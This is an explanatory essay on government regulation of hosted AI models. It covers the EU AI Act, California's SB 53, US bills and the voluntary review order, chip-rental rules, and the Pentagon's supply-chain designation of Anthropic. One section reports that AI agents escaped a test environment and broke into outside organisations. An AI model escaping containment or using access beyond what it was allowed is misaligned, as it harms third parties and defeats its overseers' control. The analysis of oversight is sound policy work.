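Providers can be stricter with teenagers. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* describes a separate ChatGPT experience for users identified as teens by age prediction, with more protection from harmful topics and more encouragement to seek real-world support. In OpenAI's video app Sora, the endless feed is off by default for these users. A teenager misclassified as an adult gets the adult experience, including late at night, when a parent is least likely to notice.

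## How governments reach the provider

Providers have mostly made their own rules for teenagers, suspected attackers and foreign customers. Governments can impose different rules more easily on a hosted model than on a downloaded one, because an identifiable company continues to run the hosted model.

Suppose a regulator finds that a model gives dangerous advice about medicines. If the model is hosted, the regulator can order the provider to hand over its test results, add a classifier or stop offering the model, and can check the next day whether the answers have changed. If the developer has published the weights, the regulator can still act against companies that distribute or host the model, but it can't control every private copy.

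The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill announced in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Developers can already do this with models they host, but they could not publish a covered model's weights and still comply unless the bill exempts downloaded copies.

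### One service, many governments

The government of the provider's home country can affect the service everywhere, as the American order against Fable 5 did in June. Other governments mainly control access to their own markets, so their influence depends on what the provider would lose by leaving. A provider facing a new rule that would cost it $300 million a year would probably leave a country that brings in $50 million a year but stay in one that brings in $5 billion.

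A provider that stays in a country's market may not have to apply that country's rules everywhere. It can set a classifier differently for each country, but it can't easily train a separate model or guard the weights differently for each one. A large market's rules about training, testing and security are therefore more likely to benefit people elsewhere than its rules about particular answers.

Governments can also make conflicting demands. A privacy authority might tell a provider to delete conversations that a foreign court has ordered it to keep.

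### Italy blocks ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority was the first Western regulator to interrupt a major chatbot's service. At the end of March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It said OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data, had shown no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy.

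The service returned on 28 April, about four weeks later. OpenAI had added clearer privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question asking Italian users their age, which is a weak check. The authority therefore got several changes from a company that had no office in the European Union.

People in Italy could get around the block. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians' use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time, which probably explains part of the recovery.

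In January 2025 the same authority issued an order against DeepSeek, which had told it that European law did not apply to the company. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model, and the order did not affect copies that Italians had downloaded or that other companies were hosting.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

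The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the threshold. Developers of such models must also test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

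On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information and evaluate a model itself, through an API or with deeper access. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Faisal (2026) notes in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. The percentage is the higher figure for any company with turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, which is a serious sum but less than two weeks' sales, and losing access to the European market would cost it more.

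### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The first cases may concern incidents during the companies' own tests. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission's AI Office asked both companies for more information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

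*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month. Faisal adds that the decision may slip into January.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. On a plain reading, this exemption covers an evaluation of an unreleased model, even if the evaluation goes badly wrong.

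The text of the Act supports two replies. First, the Act requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use, and the reference to development would mean little if the Act covered nothing before release. Second, the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an agent that escapes by accident doesn't fit that definition well. The first reply is therefore stronger, though it is hard to apply to a model that the company never puts on the market.

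The AI Act's exemption for models not yet on sale makes sense for a test that harms nobody outside the laboratory. It is harder to defend once an agent has broken into another company, whose losses are the same whether or not the model was on sale. Ordinary laws on hacking and negligence still apply, but mostly after the damage is done, while the Act is meant to make developers prevent it. This gap in the Act's coverage could also grow, because a developer can run its strongest model internally for months before offering it to customers.

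### What is law in the United States

In early December 2026 the United States had no general federal law on frontier models, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, had taken effect that January. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

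SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's emergency office within 15 days, or to tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It protects employees who report dangers. The law mainly makes companies disclose their plans and keep to them, and it doesn't let California license a model or order its withdrawal. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

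| Measure | Main effect on a provider | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | California law |
| Executive order of 2 June | Invitation to let the government test a model before release | In force, but voluntary for companies |
| White House accord of September | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Voluntary promise by six companies |
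| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies and binding safety standards | Discussion draft, not law |
| MONITOR Act | Approval needed before release of an advanced model | Bill, not law |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluation by independent organisations, without binding federal standards | Bill, not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to slow, suspend or shut down a model | Bill, not law |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people and let the government limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities.

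Most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after it became law, but the power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months in 2026, so a rule written for today's models could be out of date before it applied. The delay would give the regulator time to hire staff and write standards, and emergency orders could partly substitute for the other measures until they took effect.

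None of the three would override stronger state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate model development. Sara Jacobs, one of SAFE's sponsors, calls the new proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Companies would prefer a single national rule, but such a rule would also stop California from acting if the federal regulator did nothing.

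### Voluntary review

The order of 2 June invites developers to give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* notes that a separate clause rules out mandatory licensing.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is voluntary in name only. On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Fable 5, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman said the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release. The government declined to publish the framework it completed in August.

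The think tank's argument is persuasive, although it is a critic of the administration and one delayed launch doesn't prove that every company needs permission. A company that has just seen a rival lose its best product has good reason to agree to a request, and a request comes with no published standard to meet and no decision to appeal. Five Democratic senators complained about the same lack of clear standards in a letter, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). MONITOR would replace informal requests with a licence, which looks like a heavier burden but would be easier to challenge.

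The September accord, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), is also voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. How much the audits achieve will depend on what the auditors can see and whether they can publish it.

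### Renting computers and renting a model

Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Earlier export controls restricted shipments of chips to China, but a Chinese developer could rent the same chips in another country. Unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely.

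The rule concerns renting computers, which is quite different from renting a model.

| | Renting computers | Renting a model |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer sends | Its own software and data | Requests |
| What it can take away | The weights of a model it has trained | Answers |
| What the seller can normally see | How many chips the customer uses and for how long | The text of requests and answers |
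| Seller's main control | Ending the rental | Refusing a request, changing the model or closing the account |

A company that rents chips can train its own model and keep it after the rental ends. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, training a model like Llama 3.1 405B takes about 26 million chip-hours, or 16,000 chips running for ten weeks. A data centre operator will notice a customer of that size, even without being able to see what the customer is training.

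The chip rule doesn't stop a Chinese company from buying Claude's answers through a proxy. Anthropic's regional ban prohibits this, but breaking a company's terms is not in itself a breach of export law. Losing access to rented chips might even make distillation more attractive, since a developer with less computing power has more reason to copy from other developers' models. The developer would still need chips to train the student model.

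### Know-your-customer duties

Banks have to check who their customers are and report suspicious activity, which makes it harder to launder money. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out large amounts of AI computing power. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a version that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could be used for cyberattacks.

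These duties suit computer rental fairly well. Few customers need thousands of chips for weeks, so the checks could be thorough without affecting most people. A developer also can't easily split one training run among thousands of small accounts, because the chips have to exchange data quickly.

Customer verification is harder to apply to hosted models. Suppose the law required a provider to verify every customer who spends more than $1,000 a month. An operator with 3,500 accounts, as many as Alibaba allegedly used at its peak, could buy almost $3.5 million of use a month without being verified. Removing the threshold would mean collecting documents from more than a billion people, most of whom pay nothing. At $1 a check, that would cost over $1 billion, and the collected documents would be a very attractive target for thieves.

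Even universal checks would miss stolen keys and borrowed passports, and they would end anonymous use.

A narrower duty looks more useful. The law could require checks on resellers, companies that buy in bulk and anyone who wants dangerous capabilities with fewer safeguards. Resellers would have to keep records that let the provider tell their customers apart. Providers would also need permission to compare signs of shared ownership so they could find account pools. The duty should come with a right of appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI already do some of this checking, but a legal duty would stop a competitor from attracting customers by checking less.

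### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments are also customers and may want fewer restrictions. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from the court's opinion.

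| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gave Dario Amodei until 27 February to accept such a term |
| 26 February | Anthropic refused |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk |
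| 6 March | The department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |

The designation went further than ending a contract. It also barred other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

The Pentagon argues that the law should decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier shouldn't add its own limits. It also feared losing a tool during an operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the majority opinion that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

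A developer's ability to change a model after selling access to it makes hosting useful against criminals, but it also gives some basis to the fear that a developer could alter a model the government depends on. How serious that risk is depends on where the model runs. If the Pentagon relied on Anthropic's servers, the company could change the model overnight. If the department ran a fixed copy on government machines, the model would change only when the department installed a new version, although the refusals trained into the old one would remain. The department could also have written notice periods into the contract or kept a second supplier ready.

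Amodei argued in February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. In court, Anthropic says the government punished it for disagreeing. In its petition of 13 October, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. It also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

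### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different legal powers to designate it a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which the Pentagon had made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude and keep it out of contractors' Pentagon work.

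Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and full-court rehearings are rare.

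### Who should decide

The best argument against Anthropic's position is that nobody elected the company and its users have no vote on its policies. A company that can refuse the armed forces can also refuse a hospital, a newspaper or a political party. If only a few companies can build the strongest models and they all adopt the same limit, their terms begin to work like a law.

"Any lawful use" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because lawmakers wrote many of the existing rules when surveillance required far more labour. American agencies can buy some records of people's movements and browsing from data brokers without a warrant. Suppose an agency had 5,000 tokens of such records on each of 340 million people. Reading them all at 300 tokens a minute would take about 47,000 people a full year. Fable 5.2 could read them for about $13.6 million at its public price. Buying the records might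 be equally lawful either way, but only the model makes it practical to examine everyone.

Limits set by a company are also fragile. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, so Anthropic's refusal did not leave the Pentagon without a supplier. To survive a change of supplier, a limit needs to be in legislation. Congress could decide how far the armed forces may automate killing and what agencies may do with bulk data about Americans, and those rules would bind every supplier and the Pentagon.

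Until it does, a supplier should be free to refuse work and the government free to buy elsewhere. Excluding the supplier from other companies' contracts is a much heavier penalty. It should require evidence that the supplier is likely to sabotage the system, a chance for the supplier to reply, and a court willing to examine the government's reasons. Otherwise the government can use a security power to win a dispute over contract terms.

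Another reason for a worldwide provider not to accept every lawful use is that people with the weakest legal protection at home would then also get the least protection from the provider. Anthropic closed the account of the consultant who was building a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, and that work may well have been lawful in Mali.
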